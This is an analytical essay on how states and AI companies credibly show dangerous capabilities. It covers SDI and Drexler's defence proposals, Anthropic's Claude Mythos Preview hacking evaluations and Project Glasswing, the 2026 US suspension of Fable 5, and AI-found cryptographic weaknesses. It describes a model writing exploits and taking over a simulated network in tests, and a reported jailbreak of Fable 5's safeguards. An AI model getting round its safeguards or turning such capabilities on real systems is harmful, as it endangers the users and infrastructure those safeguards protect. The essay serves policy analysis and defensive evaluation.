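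Podvig concludes that SDI was not decisive and seriously complicated arms control. His evidence on Soviet planning is stronger than the White House's claims, which staff wrote to defend the programme. SDI did give Reagan something to trade. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered large concessions on condition that Reagan limit the programme, but Reagan refused. Soviet leaders seem to have been calmed by their own ability to get through an American shield, rather than by Reagan's promise to give them one.

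In early 1987 the Soviets removed several experiments from a spacecraft that was meant to lead to a laser weapon, because anything that looked like a weapons test in space could weaken their position in arms control talks. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, which Podvig thinks probably saved them from a diplomatic setback.

### Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack

Drexler suggested in 1987 that new technology might make it possible to separate defence from attack. His "active shields" would be weapons with built-in limits that restrict or prevent their use for attack. A computer would assess sensor data for signs of an enemy attack and keep the weapon locked until it detected one under way. Patell and Guest discuss this as a possible foreclosure guarantee, since a state armed only with such weapons could not strike first.

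They say rivals must be able to confirm that the weapons have these limits, that the limits cannot be removed, and that the owner is not building replacements without them. The limited weapons must also make up a large enough part of the arsenal. SDI shows why their share matters. An interceptor that can hit only a missile in flight is already close to an active shield, but it still alarmed a rival that faced thousands of ordinary American warheads.

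The third requirement is that neither side can fool the weapon. An owner that wanted to attack could feed it false signs of an enemy strike, while an enemy could jam its sensors so that it stayed locked during a real one. Each government would also have an incentive to propose tests it privately knew how to cheat, which would make it hard to agree on a design.

Patell and Guest think simpler limits are more promising. A missile could disable itself if it entered a particular country's airspace. It would only have to determine its location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. Nuclear states already use locks that prevent unauthorised firing, so locking weapons is feasible in principle. But those locks, which stop rogue officers, don't restrain the government that owns the weapon. A government could try to remove the new locks from its own missiles or feed them a false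 position.

Even an imperfect guarantee could be useful. If a first strike would probably fail and a defensive response would probably work, a rival would have less reason to attack now.

### Drexler's plan for building defences together

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes that rival states use advanced AI to design, build and check defensive systems on a huge scale. He does not expect governments to agree to this today, so he wants researchers to prepare detailed plans and experts from rival countries to discuss them informally. Governments could then change course late in an AI arms race, when its dangers have become hard to ignore.

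*Coercive Cooperation* gives illustrative values for the choice between seeking shared defence and seeking domination. Two states that both choose defence get 95 each. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces an uncertain result between 100 and −100. Drexler thinks governments with enough confidence in each other would choose shared defence, but that governments do not consider this option because they assume it is technically impossible.

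On Drexler's numbers, states would also need inspectors. A state gains 5 by cheating a partner that sticks to defence, and a partner that fears this will start arming too. Suppose the arms race is worth 0 on average, and a state caught cheating ends up back in it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 5%. But states may also fear a partner that would cheat anyway. If inspectors would catch cheating 20% of the time, defence is the better choice only when the risk that the partner will cheat is below 16%. If the detection rate is 50%, that limit rises to 47%. Drexler admits that 5 may be too low a value for the satisfaction of crushing an enemy, and a larger temptation would call for better inspection.

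He answers the objection that AI might favour attack by arguing that states could agree to limit offensive weapons and build far more defences. Comparing the cost of one weapon with the cost of stopping it assumes that both sides build similar amounts of each. Suppose it takes three interceptors to stop one attack drone. A state with 10,000 interceptors could still stop about 3,300 drones. If its rival was allowed only 1,000 drones, the rival would have to hide another 2,300 before the defence began to fail, so inspectors could miss some cheating without disaster.

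This is also the best answer to the fear of secret offensive weapons, but it depends on how quickly a state could make them. Drexler argues that arms companies and military laboratories would have less reason to resist a shift to defence, because the factories and skills built up in an arms race could be used for it. But the same factories could switch back to making offensive weapons. If AI lets a state build 2,300 drones in a week, inspectors who visit once a month will arrive too late.

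### The dangerous period before the defences are complete

The example of the two shields suggests that half-finished defences can be more dangerous than none. Reagan's officials saw this problem too. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze proposed moving from attack to defence in three phases, according to War on the Rocks, and Reagan promised Gorbachev stability at every stage.

Drexler thinks the change might take years, or months if AI speeds it up. A quick change would give either side less time to exploit a temporary lead, but it could shift power too far in one step. Small, matched steps would be safer, as in Powell's model, but their order matters too. The calculation about shields suggests removing the weapons needed for a first strike before deploying defences that could block retaliation.

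States could also start with defences that protect their ability to retaliate. Soviet engineers worked on a system that would destroy incoming warheads just above a missile silo. Such a short-range defence could not protect a city, so it would be of little use to a state planning to strike first, but it would make a first strike against its owner less likely to succeed. The AI equivalent might be to help a rival secure its nuclear command systems against hacking. The rival would have to be sure that the help contained no backdoor, and might reasonably prefer to do the work itself.

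### Hardening software and preventing engineered diseases

Ordinary civilian software would be an easier place to start. Drexler expects AI to make it possible to produce verified software on a large scale, meaning software with a mathematical proof that it has certain properties, such as never letting a user read another user's files. This mostly avoids Carlucci's problem, which was that Soviet experts who read SDI's programming could have learned how to beat it. A sound proof still holds after an attacker has read the code, and a rival can check the proof with its own tools.

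A proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and a flawed or rigged chip can undermine perfect software. Drexler therefore wants states to verify supply chains as well. He argues that states can build up confidence even if the checking equipment they start with is not fully trustworthy.

A state that secured the software in its own power grid and banks but kept its tools for attacking other countries' systems could look threatening, just as the owner of the missile shield could. To reassure a rival, it would have to share its software fixes. Publishing a fix makes the reassurance easier to believe, because the state gives up the chance to use the flaw it corrects against anyone who installs it. But the rival cannot know how many other flaws the state is keeping secret.

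Current evidence does not show that AI generally favours attackers or defenders. AI systems find software flaws faster than people repair them, which helps attackers for now. Defenders may gain more in the longer run, because they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. How AI will affect hidden nuclear launchers is also still disputed.

Biology may be the hardest case for defence. Drexler concedes that an engineered pandemic might be impossible to stop once it had begun, and suggests that AI could instead monitor the machines that make DNA everywhere and intervene before anyone created the pathogen. To reassure a rival, this monitoring would have to cover military laboratories as well as commercial ones, including any that a government had not declared. Drexler proposes "structured transparency", which lets inspectors verify what they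 need to know while protecting other secrets. For example, a monitor might report that a laboratory had ordered a dangerous sequence without revealing the rest of its work. He accepts that such powerful monitoring raises fears of a dystopia.

Vaccines are easier to share than a missile shield, but they can also help an attacker. A state that had secretly vaccinated its own population against a new virus could release the virus with much less fear for itself. A state could reassure others by giving them the vaccine at the same time as its own population, together with enough information to make their own supply. They could then test the vaccine themselves and keep it even if relations broke down. Gorbachev could not have done this with Reagan's shield, which existed only as a research programme.

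## Claude Mythos Preview: showing a dangerous capability and giving defenders first use

In April 2026 Anthropic had a defensive tool that already worked, which Reagan had lacked at Reykjavik. Its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find security flaws in widely used software, which the software's makers could then repair. It could also write programs that exploited those flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but let only selected organisations use it, so that they could strengthen their systems before others had similar models.

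### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The mistake let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

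*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail, ran it to test those guesses and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and interesting. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

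The OpenBSD flaw combined two mistakes that seemed harmless separately. The system did not check one of the numbers that a connecting machine sends. A second mistake could crash the system, but only if that number was below one limit and above a higher one. That should be impossible, but OpenBSD compared numbers by subtracting them, and a number far enough from the limits made the subtraction overflow, so it passed both tests.

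Claude Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. The table combines results from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

| Test | Who ran it | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing known flaws from a short description | Anthropic | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | Anthropic | 2 | 181 |
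| Open-source programs in which it gained full control | Anthropic | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | AI Security Institute | 16 | 22 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | AI Security Institute | 0 | 3 |

The Firefox result is less dramatic than it looks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the browser. Nearly every successful exploit also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed.

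The British tests are stronger evidence because Anthropic did not run them. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The institute estimated that the network attack would take a human 20 hours. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

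Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, so any rival making similar general progress could expect to acquire the same ability.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic chose to withhold the model mainly because of the exploits, although its own safety policy did not require it to. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), its testers were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then combine these into a complete one.

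The access programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block any automatically, since defenders often need to do things that look like attacks.

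Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Partners agreed to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

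On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme to qualified security professionals, with three levels of access, and began moving the Glasswing partners into it.

This was benefit-sharing by remote access, but the partners could keep the repairs they had made even if Anthropic cut them off.

### Was it marketing?

Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. Anthropic had good reasons to want that publicity. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. There was also a precedent for excessive caution. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that the last model a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely was OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless.

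Withholding the model is weak evidence of its power. Although a company with a dangerous model loses real sales by holding it back, a company that is bluffing loses very little. The promise of $100 million in free use is also weak evidence, because that use probably costs Anthropic less than the list price and may attract paying customers later.

The flaws are much better evidence, because other people can check them. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux fixed the ones Anthropic reported. Opus 4.6 had helped Mozilla's engineers fix 22 security bugs in an earlier version of Firefox, and Mythos then found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. In July, Mythos also helped a researcher break HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures.

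Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of *serious* flaws was harder to check in April, when maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so the remaining reports may be less reliable.

For some unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing the document changes the code, so once Anthropic releases the document, readers can check that the company already had it in April. Until then, they have to take Anthropic's word for what it contains.

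The announcement probably served as marketing, but its central claim was true. A more reasonable complaint is that headlines about "every major operating system" encouraged people to imagine a model that could break into anything, which neither Anthropic nor the British testers had shown.

### Revealing the ability and hiding the flaws

States face a similar choice about when to reveal secret weapons. If they reveal a weapon too early, rivals can copy it or find a defence, but if they wait too long, they lose the chance to influence anyone with it. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews several answers. In 1987 analysts at RAND proposed revealing American capabilities because Soviet leaders already feared American technology and would become less certain of their own position. The political scientist Robert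 Axelrod thought a state should usually save a new capability for wartime, when surprise would be most useful.

As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long proposed that a state has more reason to reveal a capability that is less unique and harder for a rival to counter. A state that can replace the capability loses less if the rival does counter it.

This rule explains why intelligence agencies hide individual software flaws. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, which is often easy once the flaw is known. The ability to find flaws is harder to counter, since a model can look for another flaw after one is fixed. Under Green and Long's rule, it therefore makes sense to reveal the ability and conceal the unfixed flaws. Anthropic did this, but to give defenders time to fix the flaws rather than to keep them useful for an attack,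 as a state would.

Complete secrecy was no longer possible. Anthropic had accidentally leaked the model's existence two weeks before the announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Jensen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a crisis between two states that are unsure of each other's strength. They found three situations in which a state gains by revealing a secret capability:

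- The state is much stronger than its rival realises. It can reveal a weapon instead of sending forces, and the rival may back down.
- The two are about equally strong, but the rival is gambling that it can push the crisis further. New information about the military balance may make it reconsider and give both sides time to negotiate.
- Setbacks in another conflict have made the state look weak. It can show new technology to correct that impression.

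In each case the rival has to notice and understand the demonstration. The report warns that a poorly timed demonstration can cause escalation or give the rival time to prepare.

The model applies only loosely, because no international crisis led to the Mythos announcement. The third situation fits best, if we treat the American government as the audience. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic then revealed an ability that the government could not easily ignore. The announcement changed how officials treated the company, though that may not have been Anthropic's motive.

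### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic wanted the government to take the danger seriously. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview proved that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He cited the model in arguing for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He also called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

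The government's response was erratic. President Trump first postponed an executive order on reporting advanced models because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In early June he signed a weaker version that explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. It set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports. The Center for American Progress traces this order to the Mythos announcement.

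On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview.

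Accounts of the cause differ. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

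The jailbreak report came from researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read it at Anthropic's request, called the government's response "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations for the order. Some people thought Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without permission. Others saw the order as a continuation of the dispute with the Pentagon.

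The official reason is consistent with the jailbreak, since a jailbreak matters more if a hostile army might use it. But the evidence of a jailbreak seems too weak to explain such a broad order by itself. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Political hostility probably made officials quicker to act, although no public evidence proves it.

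More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Export control specialists doubted that the government had the legal power to impose them, because the rules do not cover remote use of a model. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

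Anthropic made concessions to get this result. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them in advance. Anthropic also said it would let the government test future frontier models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

The demonstration therefore gave Anthropic influence but reduced its independence. It persuaded the government that Anthropic's models were strategically important, and governments tend to want control over strategically important technology. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, with protections against arbitrary decisions, but the government used that power without those protections.

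### Allies, China and rival companies

Allies had come to depend on the model within two months. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that close allies of the United States were already relying on Mythos for cybersecurity when the order cut off foreign governments. The ban also applied to cyber defenders from international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber defences.

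The order caused panic in Europe about depending on American AI and delighted Chinese developers of open-source models, according to Eye on AI's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026). The demonstration had made foreign customers want American technology, but the order gave them a reason to consider Chinese open-source models instead.

Project Glasswing also did little to reassure the Chinese government, although repairs to open-source software such as Linux protect Chinese users as well as American ones. Anthropic named China among the states whose hackers threatened critical infrastructure, and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official would also have noticed that a group of mostly American companies now knew about thousands of unfixed flaws. For the last days of June, the US government allowed only American organisations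 to use Mythos 5, the arrangement a rival would fear most.

Rival companies responded partly by cooperating. Google, which builds competing models, joined Glasswing at the start. It is less clear when any rival matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June comparison with GPT-5.5 covered only the simple flaws in the jailbreak report, not complex exploits. Lawfare reported in its October article on licensing that the government had asked OpenAI later in 2026 to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Officials therefore seem to have thought that model might be dangerous too. By December OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography with unreleased models. Together these signs suggest that Anthropic had a lead of some months.

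### How much got repaired

In November, seven months after the announcement, the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the total had been fixed.

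The ledger probably understates the benefit, because companies such as Apple and Microsoft can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code without Anthropic's involvement. Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-staffed organisation can handle hundreds of reports. But much of the world's critical software depends on small groups of maintainers who have other work to do, and some of them are volunteers.

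Anthropic had expected this problem and hired security professionals to check the most serious reports before sending them, so as not to overwhelm maintainers, but the checking took time. Its donations to open-source groups were far smaller than the value of the free use it promised, even though people to write and test repairs were scarcer than reports of flaws.

A fix can also help attackers for a while. Once a maintainer publishes it, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack users who have not yet installed the update. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws of this kind as well.

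Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start, but most could not use it fully. Only nine weeks passed between the announcement and the public release of Fable 5. Because Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, defenders kept their advantage after its release, but only as long as those safeguards worked.

### Does showing a lead calm a race or speed it up?

A demonstration also affects how carefully rivals develop their own systems. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft for GovAI, models two competitors who trade off safety against speed, as in the Windfall Clause model. It compares three situations: nobody knows either competitor's capability, each competitor knows only its own, and both competitors know both capabilities.

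Making capabilities public can reduce or intensify competition, depending on how far apart the competitors turn out to be. If they discover a large gap, they compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little hope of catching up. They compete harder if they discover that they are close, and take less care over safety because the small advantage gained could decide who wins.

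The standard example from the Windfall Clause, with capabilities between 0 and 2 and enmity of 0.5, shows how these effects combine. The table shows the risk of disaster under the rules of an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the slightest lead wins the race and only the winner's safety matters.

| Gap between the companies | Nobody knows either capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
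| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 0.5 (44% of cases) | 0% | 30% | 52% |
| 0.5 or more (56% of cases) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| All cases | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the first column, cutting corners is a poor bet because a company that knows neither capability cannot tell whether a small gain in speed would matter. In the second, each company sets its safety at two-thirds of its capability, up to the maximum of 1, so weak companies take large risks. Publishing both capabilities removes the danger when the gap is wide but greatly increases it when the gap is narrow. In this example, the harm slightly outweighs the benefit.

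Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on the slightest lead deciding who wins. If luck also affects who wins, a company gains less by cutting corners. Companies that know each other's capabilities then spend much more on safety, unless they are close rivals, while companies that know only their own capability keep taking risks. Making capabilities public therefore usually makes such a race safer. Emery and colleagues also find that the risk rises in all three situations if the loser's system can cause harm too. Losers tend to be the ones that cut corners, and each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's caution.

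The Mythos case fits the second effect better, because the gap was small. No leading company gave up after the announcement, and rivals had reason to think they could catch up soon, since Anthropic had told them that the ability came from general progress. They also learned that governments and large companies would badly want the ability. There is less evidence that anyone cut corners on safety as a result. Anthropic held its first model back, and its safeguards on Fable 5 were strict enough that many users complained.

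Publicity looks safer in this case than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, a small lead in finding software flaws does not win the whole AI race, and publicity does most harm when a contest is highly decisive. Second, the theoretical model leaves out governments. After April, American officials knew what such AI models could do and began to examine them before release, which made it harder for a close rival to gain time by skipping safety work. The officials had much less influence over Chinese developers of open models. Users can remove the safeguards from those models, and mistakes by those developers could harm everyone even if the developers never took the lead.

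## The cryptography announcement of December 2026: proving a capability without revealing it

Software makers could check the flaws that Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, and each flaw was safe to discuss once it was fixed. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder to demonstrate. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and much of the internet relies on the same few methods. A company that publishes a way to break one of them gives every rival and criminal the same ability, possibly years before everyone can switch to another method. If the company only claims to have found a way, people may suspect a bluff.

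### What the two companies announced

In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies did not name the affected methods or say how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

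The two companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had expected to finish in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027. They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

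The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Another discovery made the announcement confusing. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, explains that the attack would need a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built. But Anthropic also said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind those methods, yet five days later it was urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards faster.

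### How governments and markets reacted

Governments spoke before the companies did. On 2 December the NSA (2026), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic methods now in use. It told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

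According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the NSA's notice mentioned "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions. The NSA was describing the discoveries and future quantum computers together, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He did not think criminals could use it, and he left Britain's 2030 deadline for its most important systems unchanged. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption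 threat* (2026).

Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove ownership, fell by almost 14% on 3 December before recovering slightly. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that American shares opened lower and European ones barely moved, though investors were also worried about interest rates. By early on 5 December bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its level a month before (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)). It rose after the companies' statement but lost the gain the same afternoon.

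Johnson blames the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. But each attempt to reassure people also helped them guess which method was affected. The NSA's guidance suggested that RSA, a widely used older method, could serve as a stopgap with longer keys. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the version used in online finance. The companies had ruled out the post-quantum standards. That left elliptic-curve cryptography, which bitcoin uses, as the most likely location of the flaw. On 7 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) cited a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw was there.

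### Why the claim was believable

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, so each would normally gain by exposing the other's exaggerations. Their agreement is therefore some evidence for the claim, but both also benefit when people think AI is powerful. Their findings may not have been fully independent. According to the New York Times, OpenAI largely reproduced in November what Anthropic had found in October, and it is unclear how much OpenAI already knew about where to look.

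The NSA's confirmation probably mattered most. Bitcoin fell after the agencies' warning, days before the companies' first joint statement. The NSA employs people who can check the mathematics. It also spies by breaking codes, which gives it a reason to keep a new weakness secret, so it gave something up by telling everyone to switch. However, it already wanted people to switch faster, and so did Whitehouse, who used the discovery to argue that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional". His confirmation adds less than a separate discovery would, because his agency heard about the weakness from the Americans.

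The companies' new deadlines are a costly signal, because a company that was bluffing would have little reason to rush an expensive change to its own systems. The cost is modest, though, because both companies would have had to switch eventually and are paying only to do it sooner. Until they finish, the deadlines are just promises, but outsiders can partly check them by connecting to each company's website and seeing which kinds of encryption it offers.

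### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic had also earned some credibility in July by publishing an attack in full. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate American standard for post-quantum digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model needed about 60 hours, and the usage cost about $100,000.

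The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys in bits. If breaking a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the exponent to 64 reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to a September article on PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is better evidence that it works than any statement from Anthropic.

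The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such an attack is easy to check because it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK. The attacker can send the code to anyone and let them watch it recover keys. Anthropic's other July result was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting stored data. Green thinks this is harder to check because nobody can simply run it. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right claim.

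Anthropic could safely publish the HAWK attack because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. The weaknesses announced in December affect systems in use, so publishing the details would have been dangerous.

### Solving a public challenge

A company can prove that it has a method by solving a problem that nobody else can solve and publishing only the answer. RSA is well suited to this because its security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it.

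Suppose a challenger publishes the number 8,633. A patient solver can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed at the 24th attempt, with 89. A cleverer solver notices that 93² is 8,649, which is 16 more than 8,633, and that 16 is 4². So

8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) = 89 × 97.

Anyone can check this answer with one multiplication, but *it doesn't reveal which method the solver used*.

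The shortcut works quickly here only because 89 and 97 are close together. A solver who chose the number could pick an easy one, or multiply two primes they already knew, so someone else has to choose it. RSA Laboratories published a series of challenge numbers starting in 1991, and by 2020 the largest anyone had factored had 250 digits.

PostQuantum.com's article reported the factoring of two more RSA numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, which have 260 and 270 digits. Claude helped with the second. The factors prove that someone can factor numbers of this size, but they do not by themselves show whether the solvers had a new method or ran a known one well on a great many computers. They are also little evidence of whether anyone can factor RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring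 RSA-896.

This kind of demonstration needs an attack that works in practice. If VandeHei is right that the companies had not yet broken any encryption, they could not have solved a full-sized challenge in December. They might have solved a smaller one, but that would have revealed which method was weak.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A company can also write down its result and publish a hash of the document, as Anthropic did for unfixed software flaws in April. It can release the document later to show what it knew when it published the hash.

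The company should add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Suppose it wants to commit to the name of a broken encryption method, and there are only ten plausible names. Without the random number, anyone could hash each name and see which one matched.

Until the company releases the document, the hash proves nothing about the company's capabilities, since a hash of nonsense looks just like a hash of a breakthrough. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of ten guesses and later reveal only the correct guess. If a company may have found weaknesses in cryptography, others have to trust that it hasn't also found a way to make a second document with the same hash.

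Anthropic and OpenAI did not include a hash in their December statement. Adding one would have taken almost no effort, and in a few years, once most systems had switched, it would have let them show exactly what they had known in December.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, whom the two companies quote in defence of continued research, helped invent the idea in the 1980s.

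Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that she can factor 77 without telling him the factors, 7 and 11. (Real proofs use numbers with hundreds of digits.) Bob secretly picks 20, squares it to get 400, and divides by 77, which leaves a remainder of 15. He gives Alice the 15 and asks for a number whose square leaves that remainder. With large numbers, finding one is about as hard as factoring. Alice can do it because she knows the factors. She finds 13, whose square is 169, or twice 77 plus 15.

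She can't just tell him, though. Bob could subtract her 13 from his 20 and get 7, one of the factors. She proves that she knows such a number as follows:

1. Alice picks a random number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, and she sends Bob the 23.
2. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for her random number. She sends 10, and he checks that its square leaves 23.
3. If it lands tails, he asks for her random number times her secret one. That is 130, which leaves 53, so she sends 53. Bob checks that 53² leaves the same remainder as 23 × 15. Both leave 37.

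If Alice were bluffing, she could prepare for heads or tails but not both, so Bob would catch her half the time. Over 20 rounds, with a new random number each time, a bluffer has less than one chance in a million of passing them all. Bob sees only random numbers and products disguised by them, so he learns nothing about 13.

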